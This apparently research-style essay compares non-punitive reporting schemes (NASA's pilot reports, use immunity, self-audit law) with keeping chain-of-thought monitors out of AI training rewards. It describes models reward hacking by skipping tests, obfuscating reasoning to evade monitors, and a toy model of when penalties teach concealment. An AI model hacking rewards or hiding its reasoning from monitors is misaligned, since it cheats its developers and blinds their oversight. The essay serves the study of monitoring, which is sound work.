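# Separating detection from sanction in human institutions and AI training

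## What it means to separate detection from sanction

Separating detection from sanction means not using what one channel reveals about an error or misdeed to decide how to punish it. The United States has run a reporting scheme for pilots on this principle since the mid-1970s, on the theory that people will keep reporting if they don't expect to be punished for what they report. AI developers have recently taken up a similar idea by excluding a model's written reasoning from the score used to train it, in the hope that they can keep detecting misbehaviour by reading that reasoning.

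Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs past her assigned altitude. No other aircraft is near, and possibly nobody else notices. She reports the mistake to NASA, which has no power over her licence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does, but under its circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA withholds her name and the FAA promises not to use her report in any enforcement action, unless it concerns a crime or an accident.

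Now suppose developers training a language model give it a half-finished code repository and tell it to make every unit test pass (a unit test is a small program that checks one piece of the code). The model writes out its reasoning before it edits anything. In one example from OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), the model planned in its reasoning to add a few lines that skip all the tests, and then added them. Suppose also that an automatic scorer receives only the finished code, while a separate program reads the reasoning and alerts the developers without changing the model's score.

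*Detection* is finding out, through a report, audit or monitor, that a person or model has erred or misbehaved. A *sanction* is a penalty imposed because of what was detected: discipline, lost pay or a lost promotion for a person, or a lower score for a model in training. (The word does not imply that a model minds.) *Separation* is a rule or technical barrier that stops information from one detection channel from affecting the sanction. Information from other channels can still affect it. The FAA can open a case based on radar data that shows the pilot's climb, and the score can fall if the scorer can recognise skipped tests in the finished code.

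### How a score changes a model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by grading its attempts at tasks. OpenAI's guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* summarises the process as "sample, grade, update". The model first makes several attempts at the same task. A *grader*, which may be a simple program or another language model, then gives each attempt a numerical score, the *reward*. Finally, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle repeats across the whole set of tasks, often several times.

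The algorithm reinforces whatever raises the reward, including tricks the developers never wanted. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, skipping all the tests is a reward hack if the grader counts skipped tests as passed.

A grader can work with very little information. In the guide's worked example, a model answers questions about a company's security policy with a label (yes, no or needs review) and a short explanation. One grader compares the label with the correct one, and a second, which is a language model, scores the explanation between 0 and 1. The reward is the average of the two scores, and the model's reasoning is not graded.

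That reasoning is the *chain of thought*, the text a reasoning model writes before it acts or answers. Some notation makes its position clearer. Call the task $x$, the chain of thought $c$, and the answer or actions $y$. In a simple form of the policy-gradient method, the family of algorithms that the guide describes, each attempt moves the weights $\theta$ in proportion to

$$(R - \bar{R})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c, y \mid x)$$

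Here $\pi_\theta(c, y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes reasoning $c$ and answer $y$, $R$ is the attempt's reward, and $\bar{R}$ is the average reward for attempts at the same task. With separation, $R$ depends on $y$ but not on $c$. Without it, a developer might use $R(y) - \lambda m(c)$ as the reward, where $m(c)$ scores how suspicious the reasoning looks and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Training can raise this penalized reward by making the model hack less, or by making the reasoning look cleaner while the hacking continues, which researchers call *obfuscation*.

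$c$ sits inside the logarithm in both cases, so even a grader that never receives the reasoning produces a score that reinforces the reasoning behind the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) says that training shapes the chain of thought indirectly, through its contribution to a well-rewarded answer. It adds that if developers reward final answers for looking good, some of that pressure can reach the reasoning, because many of the same weights produce both. Separation removes the direct incentive to write innocent-looking reasoning, but some indirect incentives remain.

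### What a monitor reads

A *monitor* is a system that reads a model's reasoning, actions or internal state and flags suspected misbehaviour. In OpenAI's 2025 work, the monitor was GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, with a suitable prompt. It caught far more hacks when it read the chain of thought together with the actions than when it read the actions alone. The reasoning often included the words "Let's hack", which are easier to spot than a bug planted in ten thousand lines of code. *Monitorability* is how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from what it observes. In an example from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out.

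An *internal detector* reads the model's activations, the numbers computed inside the network as it runs, instead of the text. The most common design is a *probe*, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) defines as a classifier on those activations that labels examples honest or deceptive. Researchers record the activations on examples they have already labelled, then fit the classifier, which is often just a weighted sum with a threshold.

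This works only if deception produces a reasonably consistent pattern inside the network, and it may not. *Telling FIBS* (2026) cites findings that models may represent different forms of deception differently, so it trains more flexible detectors on a more varied set of falsehoods. *AgentDecept* (2026) defines falsification, concealment and equivocation separately. It also relays a warning against treating a probe's score as direct access to what a model believes, so an alarm from a probe is a reason to investigate further.

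Developers combine the two kinds of monitor. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system in which probes run first, reviewer models then read the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript before deciding whether a human should step in. Developers can run all of these checks without feeding any alerts into the reward.

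### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

A promise not to punish someone for what they reveal can mean several different things, and the choice decides how much misconduct goes unpunished.

*Use immunity* in American criminal law is a precise version of the narrowest promise. Prosecutors may compel a witness to testify, but they may not use against her the testimony or anything investigators derive from it, directly or indirectly. They may still prosecute her for the same offence with evidence obtained independently, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Derivative Use Immunity* explains. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) that this immunity is as broad as the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination, so the government does not have to offer the witness anything broader. Prosecutors may also charge her with perjury if she testifies falsely.

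Forgiving the act goes further. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Transactional Immunity Distinguished* describes a form of immunity that rules out prosecution for the offence itself, however strong the independent evidence. The FAA offers pilots a milder protection, in addition to its promise about the reports. If the radar data expose the climb, the FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, she reported it to NASA within ten days, and she meets some further conditions. The equivalent in training would be a grader that recognised the skipped tests but did not lower the attempt's score because of them.

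Another way to protect a pilot who reports a problem is to remove her identity from the report. NASA returns the strip of the form that carries her name and deletes identifying details from the rest, so readers learn about the confusing instruction without learning who reported it. Training has no close counterpart to this. The algorithm applies each score to the attempt that received it, and there is only one set of weights to adjust, so removing a name from the transcript would not shield the model from the adjustment.

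A measure can also be a *held-out measure*, which someone records without any reward or penalty following for the person measured, her manager or the institution. A familiar example in machine learning is the validation set, a group of tasks used to check a model but not to train it. Even so, validation results tend to end up influencing training. The OpenAI guide advises programmers to evaluate the model during training and to revise the data or the grader if needed. When programmers make those revisions, the results affect the training indirectly.

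Hiding a model's reasoning from the grader resembles use immunity, because the reasoning cannot be used against the model but a hack that shows in its output can still be punished. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the September 2026 guidelines in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommend that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, and that developers tune the graders to penalise models that exploit the test environment.

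The resemblance to legal immunity does not extend to derived evidence. Suppose that a monitor reads the model's plan to skip the tests, and the developers then repair the grader so that skipping them earns no reward. The developers have not penalized the reasoning, but they have used it to prevent the hack from being rewarded. A court applying the American immunity statute would ask whether the evidence was derived from compelled testimony. Training has no such rule, and developers would probably not want one, since fixing loopholes is much of the reason for monitoring. Korbak and colleagues warn that this practice might put evolutionary pressure on the chain of thought over many training runs. Developers patch the hacks they find in the reasoning, so the hacks that survive tend to be those the reasoning does not reveal.

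The FAA also uses reports to correct defects in the airspace, for example by rewording a confusing instruction. The pilot loses nothing from such a correction, but a model in training loses a source of reward when someone closes a loophole.

A monitor can influence training even when its output is kept out of the reward, so it is not necessarily a held-out measure. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking misalignment flags during reinforcement learning and using them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. A flag doesn't lower the score of any single attempt, but it can strongly affect what happens to the run, which presumably matters to the people who want the run to finish.

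### Reports and traces

The two opening cases also differ in whether the pilot controls the record. Her account is a *self-report*, and she chooses whether to write it and what to include. A flight data recorder leaves a *trace*, a record that observers can read whether or not she wants them to. According to the FAA's notes on the NASA database, even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in clear-air turbulence often differ considerably from the recorder's figure. The FAA advises against using the reports to measure trends because NASA does not investigate most of them and an unknown share of incidents is never reported to it.

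The distinction between reports and traces matters because fear of punishment damages them differently. A frightened reporter can stay silent or slant her account. Fear alone doesn't stop a trace from being recorded, so a trace loses its value only if something alters it or the process that produces it.

A chain of thought has features of both. It consists of sentences, like a report, but the model does not file it with anyone, and the monitor reads it regardless. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why it may reveal misbehaviour, and these match the distinction fairly well. The first is necessity. In the standard design of language models, a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. The model therefore cannot do hard tasks without writing down some of its reasoning, though the incriminating part could still be missing or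 unreadable. The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to think out loud even when they don't need to. Where only propensity is at work, the text is closer to a self-report, and a change in training could more easily remove it.

The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* summarises a March 2026 study that tested whether more than 13 models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. Success rates ranged from 0.1 to 36.1 percent, and most were below 10 percent. When the instructions concerned the final answer, success rates ranged from 37.8 to 69.3 percent. GPT-5.2, told not to use the word "XOR", used it several times, wrote in its reasoning that it had made a mistake, and then used the word four more times. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their control by at most four percentage points.

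So the chain of thought behaved more like a trace than a report, at least in those models. But the study measured only whether the models followed an instruction. Training can lead a model to disguise its reasoning without any instruction, by reinforcing attempts whose reasoning happened to look innocent. Activations are not self-reports, but training can disguise them in the same way, because reinforcement learning changes the network that produces them.

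### What the evidence has to settle

A good test of whether separation preserves information needs an independent measure of what people or models actually did, besides counts of reports or alarms. A rise in reports may reflect more candour, but also more errors or more trivial reports, and a fall in a monitor's alarms could mean that misbehaviour is rarer or better hidden. OpenAI had an independent measure in an experiment where penalised agents learned to hide their intent, and the result led it to advise against strong pressure on the chain of thought.

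Separating detection from sanction can also leave detected misbehaviour uncorrected. Use immunity does little harm when there is plenty of independent evidence, but a great deal when the protected channel is the only source. If only the model's reasoning reveals a hack, the grader keeps rewarding it, and training makes it more common even though the monitor has detected it. In OpenAI's monitored run, the agent found two hacks that worked in nearly all of its training environments, and the hacking rate climbed each time until staff noticed and patched the flaw by hand. Korbak and colleagues, who favour protecting the chain of thought, concede that some direct supervision of reasoning might improve models substantially, and that a firm commitment to avoid it could hinder such improvements.

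Silence in pilots and clean-looking reasoning in models may not have the same cause. A pilot who keeps quiet has usually thought about what might happen to her if she spoke up. Training can produce a model with clean-looking reasoning without any such thought occurring in the process, because other kinds of reasoning scored worse. If that is the only cause in models, decades of experience with pilots are of little help in predicting how a model will respond to a particular penalty. That experience becomes much more relevant if models also come to anticipate penalties and conceal things to avoid them.

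## Theory: when a penalty stops the act and when it stops the evidence

Anyone who faces a penalty that depends on evidence can avoid it either by stopping the misbehaviour or by no longer producing the evidence. Which is easier depends largely on how likely the misbehaviour is to be discovered anyway. The calculation is simplest for a person who has already made a mistake.

### When a person reports her own mistake

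Let $s$ be the sanction she expects if she reports the mistake. If she keeps quiet, the authority catches her anyway with probability $q$ and imposes a larger sanction $S$. Reporting brings her some benefit $b$, such as help in fixing the problem, and costs her $c$ in time and embarrassment. She ends up with $b - c - s$ if she reports and expects $-qS$ if she doesn't, so she reports if

$$s < qS + b - c$$

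Suppose that $q = 0.05$, $S = 100$ and $b - c = 1$. Her expected sanction if she stays silent is 5, and the right-hand side comes to 6. She will report if the sanction for reporting is 5, but not if it is 6 or more. Even a 90 percent discount for self-reporting would leave a sanction of 10, so she would stay silent.

The threshold depends heavily on $q$. If the authority caught half of all silent offenders, she would report at any sanction below 51. A discount that works where detection is common can therefore fail where it is rare, which is where the authority most needs reports. If reporting is burdensome enough, she won't report even with full immunity. With $b - c = -6$, the threshold is $-1$, so the authority would have to make reporting easier or pay her to report.

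### A smaller sanction instead of none

The inequality covers only what happens after the mistake. Sanctions are also meant to make people careful beforehand, and immunity could undermine that. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) analysed how people act beforehand together with whether they report themselves afterwards, and proposed an alternative to full immunity. The authority punishes people who report themselves, but by no more than they would expect to lose by staying silent.

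Their basic model leaves out $b$ and $c$, so the right sanction for a self-reporter is $qS$, or 5 in the example. Someone considering the act expects to lose 5 whether or not she reports it later, so the offer doesn't make the act more attractive. Under full immunity she would lose nothing, and anyone who stood to gain from the act would commit it. If we restore $b - c = 1$, the authority can set the sanction at 5.9 and still get the report, and she is only 0.1 better off than if she had kept quiet.

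The scheme also saves work. If 200 of 1,000 people commit the act and the authority examines 5 percent at random, it examines 50 people without self-reporting. With self-reporting, the 200 have already come forward, and it examines 5 percent of the other 800, which is 40. People who dislike risk benefit too, because they pay a small certain sum instead of facing a small chance of a large one. Kaplow and Shavell found that the saving grows if examinations sometimes reach the wrong result, since the authority then has to examine more people to keep up deterrence. In that case, everyone the authority punishes for failing to report is innocent, because all the guilty have already reported.

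Self-reporting brings no such saving when officers watch the roadside for speeding, because just as many officers are needed to watch the other drivers.

The weakness of a reduced sanction is that the same amount has to suit everyone. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that some people will stay silent because they underestimate the risk, don't realise they broke a rule, or know that detection is unlikely in their own case. In the example, someone with a 2 percent chance of detection won't report if the reduced sanction is above 3, so a sanction of 5 keeps her silent. The authority is unlikely to get her information from another source. Full immunity would get her to report, and it weakens deterrence least when detection is rare, because giving up an expected sanction of 5 matters less than giving up one of 50.

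Under use immunity, the authority doesn't have to choose a number, so it doesn't need to know the reporter's $q$. She expects to lose $qS$ from independent detection whether or not she reports. That loss cancels out of her decision to report, so she reports whenever $b$ exceeds $c$, but it still discourages the act. However, the authority has to keep investigating people who have already reported, which Kaplow and Shavell's scheme avoids.

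This works only if the report doesn't lead investigators to other evidence. In the example, she stays silent if reporting would raise her chance of punishment from 5 percent to 6. That is a good reason for the American rule to also cover evidence found through the report.

### Firms that avoid finding out

Kaplow and Shavell assume that people mostly know what they have done, but a large firm may not know that it is breaking an environmental rule until it pays for an audit. In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) asked why firms audit themselves too little. Their main example is the Coors Brewing Company, which reviewed its operations in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines based on the company's own disclosure. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, the state would never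 have known about the violations without the company's investigation.

In their model, an audit creates a problem because the documents and informed employees it leaves behind make the regulator more likely to detect a violation. In their numerical example, the regulator detects 30 percent of violations if the firm has investigated and 15 percent if it hasn't.

Those probabilities are enough to deter a firm from auditing. Suppose a violation does $1 million of harm, and the regulator wants a firm that knows about the violation to weigh that harm correctly. It sets the fine at $3.33 million, so a firm that audits and leaves the problem alone expects to pay 30 percent of that, or $1 million. A firm that never audits expects to pay only $500,000. If the repair costs $600,000, auditing and repairing would save society $400,000, minus the cost of the audit. But the firm would be at least $100,000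 worse off, so it doesn't audit. If the repair costs more than the harm, the firm wouldn't make it, and an audit would only double its expected fine.

Sweeping immunity would remove the firm's fear of auditing, but also much of its reason to prevent or fix violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico instead propose raising fines for firms that didn't investigate. In the example above, the fine would be $3.33 million after an audit and $6.67 million without one, so auditing would not change the expected fine of $1 million. Consistent with this reasoning, Guerrero and Innes found in state-level data that limited audit protections tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity tended to increase it.

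A regulator usually can't see how thoroughly a firm investigated itself, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest using signals it can see, such as how the violation came to light. In their example, the regulator finds a revealing internal document in 70 percent of the cases it detects at firms that investigated and 20 percent at firms that didn't. It fines the firm four-thirds of the harm if it found such a document and eight times the harm if it didn't. The expected fine then equals the harm for both kinds of firm. (The printed article gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but the expected fine equals the harm only if it is four-thirds.) So a document that would normally incriminate the firm reduces its fine, because it is evidence that the firm investigated.

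Another signal is whether the firm discloses what it found. Pfaff and Sanchirico are warier of this signal because a firm can report a moderate violation to draw attention away from a serious one. The same worry applies to any scheme that rewards confessions without checking whether they are complete.

All of these schemes assume that the authority will do what it announced. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) considers a *principal* (an employer or other party who relies on someone else's work) who may not carry out a threat. It shows that when information about the worker, or *agent*, is easier to get, the threat can become harder to believe, which weakens the agent's incentives. For example, a manager might threaten to replace any supplier who delivers late. If she can easily find out that a late supplier is competent and had one careless week, she will probably keep him, and he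 can count on that. Her threat is more believable if she sees only the late delivery.

In that paper the principal gains from knowing less because it keeps her strict, which is nearly the reverse of the usual argument for separation. *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (Crémer, 2009) is closer to the usual argument. It shows that reducing the information that flows between principal and agent can strengthen the agent's incentive to reveal what he knows. In both papers, knowing less helps the principal commit. A pilot can more easily believe that the FAA won't punish her for a report if NASA removes her name than if the FAA receives her name and promises not to act on it.

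### When training penalises what the reasoning reveals

A toy model can do for training what the inequality does for the reporter. It is an illustration made up for this comparison, not a published result. Suppose that a model hacks on any given attempt with probability $h$, and that when it hacks, its chain of thought reveals the hack with probability $d$. A hack adds $g$ to the reward. A monitor reads the reasoning, flags every hack that it reveals, and each flag subtracts $L$. On average, hacking then changes the reward by

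$$J = h(g - Ld)$$

To see which way training pushes, take the derivative of $J$ with respect to the log-odds of each probability. The log-odds of $h$ are $\ln\frac{h}{1-h}$. They are convenient because they can take any value while $h$ stays between 0 and 1, and a small increase in them raises $h$ by $h(1-h)$ times as much. The two gradients are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\,\text{logit}(h)} = h(1-h)(g - Ld), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial\,\text{logit}(d)} = -\,hL\,d(1-d)$$

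A negative number means that training makes the behaviour less likely. With $g = 0.5$ and $h = 0.5$, the numbers are:

| Penalty $L$ | Disclosure $d$ | Push on hacking | Push on disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.10 | −0.045 |
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.025 | −0.12 |
| 1 | 0.4 | +0.025 | −0.12 |
| 0 | any value | +0.125 | 0 |

When the reasoning reveals 90 percent of hacks, hacking falls about twice as fast as disclosure. At 60 percent, disclosure falls almost five times as fast as hacking. Below 50 percent, hacking again raises the model's expected reward despite the penalty, because the model keeps $g$ every time and loses $L$ less than half the time. Without the penalty, hacking grows, but disclosure does not change.

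In this example, the penalty mainly stops the act when $d$ is above about 0.81 and mainly stops the evidence when $d$ is below it, but this threshold depends on how common hacking already is. If the model hacks on 95 percent of attempts and reveals 90 percent of its hacks, the push on hacking is only −0.019, against −0.086 on disclosure. So a penalty that developers introduce after hacking has become routine mostly teaches the model to stop mentioning it. A larger penalty improves the balance somewhat. With $L = 5$, $d = 0.6$ and $h = 0.5$, the two pushes are about equal (−0.625 on hacking and −0.60 on disclosure).

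The gradients give only the first step, and the penalty keeps pushing disclosure down at every later step. If we start from $h = 0.5$ and $d = 0.9$ with $L = 1$ and follow both gradients in small steps, hacking drops to about 7 percent by the time disclosure has fallen to 50 percent. After that, the expected penalty no longer outweighs the gain from hacking, and hacking climbs back. When disclosure reaches 10 percent, hacking is at 50 percent, as at the start, but the monitor now flags 5 percent of attempts instead of 45. Anyone watching only the flags would think that the penalty had worked. If disclosure instead starts at 99 percent, hacking almost disappears and disclosure barely moves.

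In the toy model, hiding a hack carries no risk, so even a tiny penalty on the reasoning makes disclosure a little less likely. The person in the earlier example, by contrast, reports without hesitation at a sanction of 5, because staying silent is also risky.

Developers could add such a risk. Suppose a grader that reads only the output catches a share $q$ of the hidden hacks and subtracts $S$ for each, while the penalty for a revealed hack is only $s$. The push on disclosure becomes $h\,d(1-d)(qS - s)$, which is positive if $s$ is less than $qS$. This is Kaplow and Shavell's condition in another setting. But the scheme needs a grader that catches a fair share of the hidden hacks, and developers rely on the reasoning largely because such graders are hard to build. It also gives up the separation of detection from sanction, since something has to read the reasoning to decide which penalty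 applies, and a model could learn to write empty confessions.

Separation with a better output grader is simpler. If the grader catches 60 percent of hacks from the output alone, whether or not the reasoning discloses them, and $L = 1$, the push on hacking is −0.025 and the push on disclosure is zero. This separation is the training version of use immunity. If the grader catches fewer than half of the hacks, hacking still grows until the developers repair the task or the grader.

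### What the toy model leaves out

The toy model's largest omission is that $h$ and $d$ can't be adjusted independently in a real network. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (ICLR 2026) shows that the indirect pressure Korbak and colleagues warned of can be enough to keep bad behaviour from showing in a model's reasoning. This happens partly because a model generates each word based on the earlier ones, so safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely, and training then reinforces both. In the toy model's terms, the push on disclosure may be negative even when flags carry no penalty.

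*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports experiments in which reasoning became obfuscated in two environments under the task reward alone, and more so when the reward included the monitor's verdict. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) cites work in which models learned concealment from synthetic documents that described monitoring incentives, without a penalty on any particular attempt. Separation therefore protects less in practice than the bottom row of the table suggests.

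The toy model can also make the penalty look worse than it is, because it assumes that a hack succeeds just as easily when the reasoning doesn't mention it. A complicated hack may need to be planned in writing. Suppose that hiding a hack lowers the reward by $k$ because the model performs worse without the written plan. The push on disclosure then becomes $h\,d(1-d)(k - L)$, so a penalty smaller than $k$ doesn't reduce disclosure. But when the reasoning reveals nearly every hack, the penalty has to exceed $g$ to discourage hacking. Both conditions can hold only if $k$ is greater than $g$, which means that a hidden hack wouldn't be worth attempting. That may be true of long, difficult hacks, but it is unlikely to be true of skipping a test, which takes a line or two of code.

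Hacks also differ in how often the model's reasoning reveals them, and a single $d$ averages over those differences. Suppose a model can use one hack that its reasoning reveals 90 percent of the time and another that it reveals 20 percent of the time. With $g = 0.5$ and $L = 1$, the first loses 0.4 on average and the second gains 0.3. Training removes the first and makes the second more common, so the average rate of disclosure falls even though the model hasn't learned to hide anything. False alarms can also reduce disclosure. If the monitor sometimes flags innocent reasoning for mentioning tests or graders, the penalty discourages the model from mentioning them at all.

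### The pressure that remains when the monitor is held out

Developers who keep a monitor out of the reward still want to act on what it finds. They might train several models and release the one with the fewest flags. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025), MacDermott argues that this is not just a slower way of training against the monitor. MacDermott imagines a developer with a long list of training methods, only 10 percent of which produce an *aligned* model, meaning one that really pursues what its developers intend. A test passes 90 percent of aligned models and fails 90 percent of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model's weights is enough to make it pass.

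If the developer penalises models for failing the test during training, MacDermott expects the misaligned ones to make that small change, so the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10 percent. If the developer instead tests models only after training, discards any that fail and tries another method, the chance is 50 percent, because out of 100 methods, 9 of the 10 aligned models pass and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. This requires more training, since only 18 percent of models pass and the developer needs between five and six attempts on average.

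The 50 percent figure follows from the setup, but the 10 percent figure is a judgement about how training behaves, as MacDermott admits. He also accepts that real developers don't draw methods at random. They use past test results to choose what to try next, so they can overfit to the test.

Information theory limits how much pressure selection can apply. Picking one run out of eight takes three yes-or-no answers, or 3 bits, so the monitor's readings can contribute at most 3 bits to the choice. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) uses this kind of count to study analysts who compute many statistics and report the most striking one. The more the choice depends on noise in the results, the more exaggerated the reported figure is. If measurement error has standard deviation $\sigma$, picking the best of $m$ results exaggerates that result by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln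 m}$ on average, or $2.04\sigma$ for eight. If the analyst chooses without looking at the results, the average exaggeration is zero. A developer who picks the run with the fewest flags should therefore measure it again on fresh tasks before trusting its score.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues derived a tighter limit for a different quantity, how far selection shifts the distribution of outcomes, in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024). They studied picking the best of $n$ answers from a language model, but the same calculation applies to independent training runs that follow one recipe. The shift, measured as a *KL divergence* (how much two probability distributions differ), is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. For eight runs that is 1.20 nats, or 1.74 bits. Mroueh's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives similar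 bounds for other measures of the difference.

Picking from eight runs can make any property of the chosen model at most eight times as likely. If one run in a million would produce a model that hides its hacking, selection raises the risk to at most eight in a million. A penalty on every attempt doesn't have this limit. Over 100,000 attempts, the flags could carry up to 100,000 bits of information. The algorithm uses only a small part of that, but about 20 bits are enough to turn a one-in-a-million behaviour into a near certainty.

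Selection can still do harm, though. Suppose that one training run in twenty produces a model that hacks without mentioning it, and that such a model always gets the fewest flags. A developer who trains one model has a 5 percent chance of getting one like that. A developer who trains eight and picks the one with the fewest flags has a 34 percent chance. Repeating this for ten rounds, each starting from the previous winner, could apply up to 30 bits of selection pressure in total.

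Developers can reduce the pressure by using less detail from the monitor's scores. If they discard the half of the eight runs that the monitor scores worse and choose at random among the other four, the monitor contributes only 1 bit to the choice, and Russo and Zou's limit on the exaggeration falls to $1.18\sigma$.

Holding a detector out is not always better. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that training on a test can also make more models aligned. If training raised the aligned share from 10 percent to 60 percent but made the test worthless, the developer would still do better than MacDermott's 50 percent. The reply suggests that this is most plausible early in training, before a model can fake the test and before its values have settled. It also questions whether a developer would have enough fresh attempts, since the developer can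 afford to discard only so many runs, and methods from the same research community may well fail together.

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* treats iterating against a detector, and even training against one, as potentially useful, and more useful the more robust the detector is, meaning the harder it is to fool. In the toy model, a robust detector's $d$ starts close to 1 and stays there under pressure.

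## Experiments on people: punishment, pay and honest answers

If the reporting inequality is right, people should admit more when the sanction for admitting is smaller. This is hard to test in real institutions, because a new policy usually changes several things at once and nobody knows how much people were leaving out before. In an experiment, researchers can change only what people expect to happen if they tell the truth, and sometimes they also know what the truth is.

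### Children who peeked at a toy

*The effects of punishment and appeals for honesty on children's truth-telling behavior* (Talwar, Arruda and Yachison, 2015) tested 372 children aged four to eight. *How to get kids to tell the truth?* (Jones, 2015) describes the procedure. An experimenter placed a toy behind each child, told the child not to look at it, and left the room for a minute while a hidden camera filmed. While the experimenter was away, 251 of the children (67.5 percent) peeked. When the experimenter came back and asked, 66.5 percent of the peekers denied it.

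The experimenter told each of six groups something different just before asking whether they had peeked. The experimenter told some children that it didn't matter if they had peeked, and others that they would be in trouble if they had. Some also heard an appeal to honesty, either that the experimenter would be happy if they told the truth or that telling the truth was the right thing to do. The table gives the share of peekers in each group who lied.

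| Appeal | No punishment | Threat of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| None | over 85% | over 80% |
| "I will feel happy" | 35% | 60% |
| "The right thing to do" | 45% | 86% |

The figure for threatened children who heard no appeal comes from The Conversation, and the others come from Jones.

The threat nearly doubled lying among children who heard that honesty was the right thing to do, and the paper's abstract reports this difference as statistically significant. The abstract does not report a significant difference for the other appeal, and The Conversation reports that around 50 percent of children in that condition lied with or without the threat. If the peekers were spread evenly across the groups, each group had about 42 children. The 41-point gap for the moral appeal would then have a margin of error of about 18 points, and the 25-point gap for the other appeal would have a margin of about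 21, so the second result is much less certain. The table also calls for some caution because Jones reports that older children lied less, while the abstract reports that they lied more.

Without an appeal, removing the threat did not help. This is consistent with the inequality, because a child who thinks nobody saw her gains nothing by confessing, and the appeals gave her something to gain. Children may also not have believed the assurance on its own, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

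The accounts disagree about what the threat was. The Conversation quotes it as "you will be in trouble if you peeked", which is a sanction for the act. Jones describes it as a threat of trouble for lying. The first version seems more likely, since the reassurance given to the other children was also about peeking. The difference matters because a penalty for lying gives a child a reason to be honest, whereas a penalty for peeking gives her a reason to lie. American law uses the same difference when it grants a witness immunity but still allows a perjury charge. If The Conversation is right, McGill University's headline, *Punishing kids for lying just doesn’t work*, goes beyond what the experiment tested.

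Education Week (2014) reports that most of the children came from white middle- and upper-income families. It also relays the researchers' suggestion that appeals may work only before a child first answers. A child who has already lied tends to stick to the lie. If adults are similar, a promise of protection made only after an institution has started asking questions may come too late for many of them.

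A single threat from a stranger is also very different from living under punishment for years. Trum describes how Talwar and Kang Lee compared two schools in West Africa, one of which relied on severe corporal punishment. Pupils at that school lied more often and more skilfully. But the researchers did not assign children to the schools, so something else about the schools or the families could explain the difference.

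Later work found ways to reduce lying without changing the sanction. Brock University's *Brock research provides tips to reduce children’s lying* (2024) describes a study in which children either promised to be honest or looked in a mirror and talked about themselves. The promise reduced lying among seven- and eight-year-olds, and the mirror worked best for three- and four-year-olds. Evans, one of the researchers, also recommends that parents shorten a punishment when a child confesses, for example from two weeks without screens to one, and tell the child why. This resembles Kaplow and Shavell's reduced sanction. If confessing halves the punishment, a child who thinks the chance of being caught is below one half would still do better to say nothing.

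### Auditors who found a mistake

Adults at work risk more than a telling-off, and they often know about other people's mistakes as well as their own. In *Error Management in Audit Firms*, Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2014) studied whether junior auditors would report an error that the firm's own reviewers had missed. The detailed figures below come from their earlier version, *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* (2010).

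The analysis covers 190 German auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, with an average of ten months' experience. They read a case about a fictitious firm and imagined working there. In the case, the auditor is tidying up a file shortly before the client publishes its accounts and notices that an adjustment is wrong. Correcting it shows that the client has overstated its income by €998,000, just below the €1 million at which the firm treats a misstatement as material. The client's president wants as few adjustments as possible, and the partner in charge of the office has passed that wish on to the staff.

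Gold and colleagues randomly varied three details. The error was either the reader's own or that of a colleague called Andreas Meyer. It was either *mechanical*, meaning that someone had got the arithmetic wrong, or *conceptual*, meaning that someone had left out a necessary step. And the office had either a *blame* climate, in which reporting the error would make the auditor's annual evaluation much worse, or an *open* one, in which it would not affect the evaluation unless she kept making the same error. The auditors then rated how likely they would be to report the problem, from 0 to 10. These are the averages, adjusted for experience in reviewing:

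| Error | Blame climate | Open climate |
|---|---|---|
| Own | 8.80 | 8.65 |
| Colleague's | 7.86 | 8.91 |
| Mechanical | 8.14 | 9.09 |
| Conceptual | 8.53 | 8.48 |

The open climate increased auditors' willingness to report a colleague's error by about half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread). It had no detectable effect on their willingness to report their own errors, which fits poorly with the theory because the theory is about people who report themselves.

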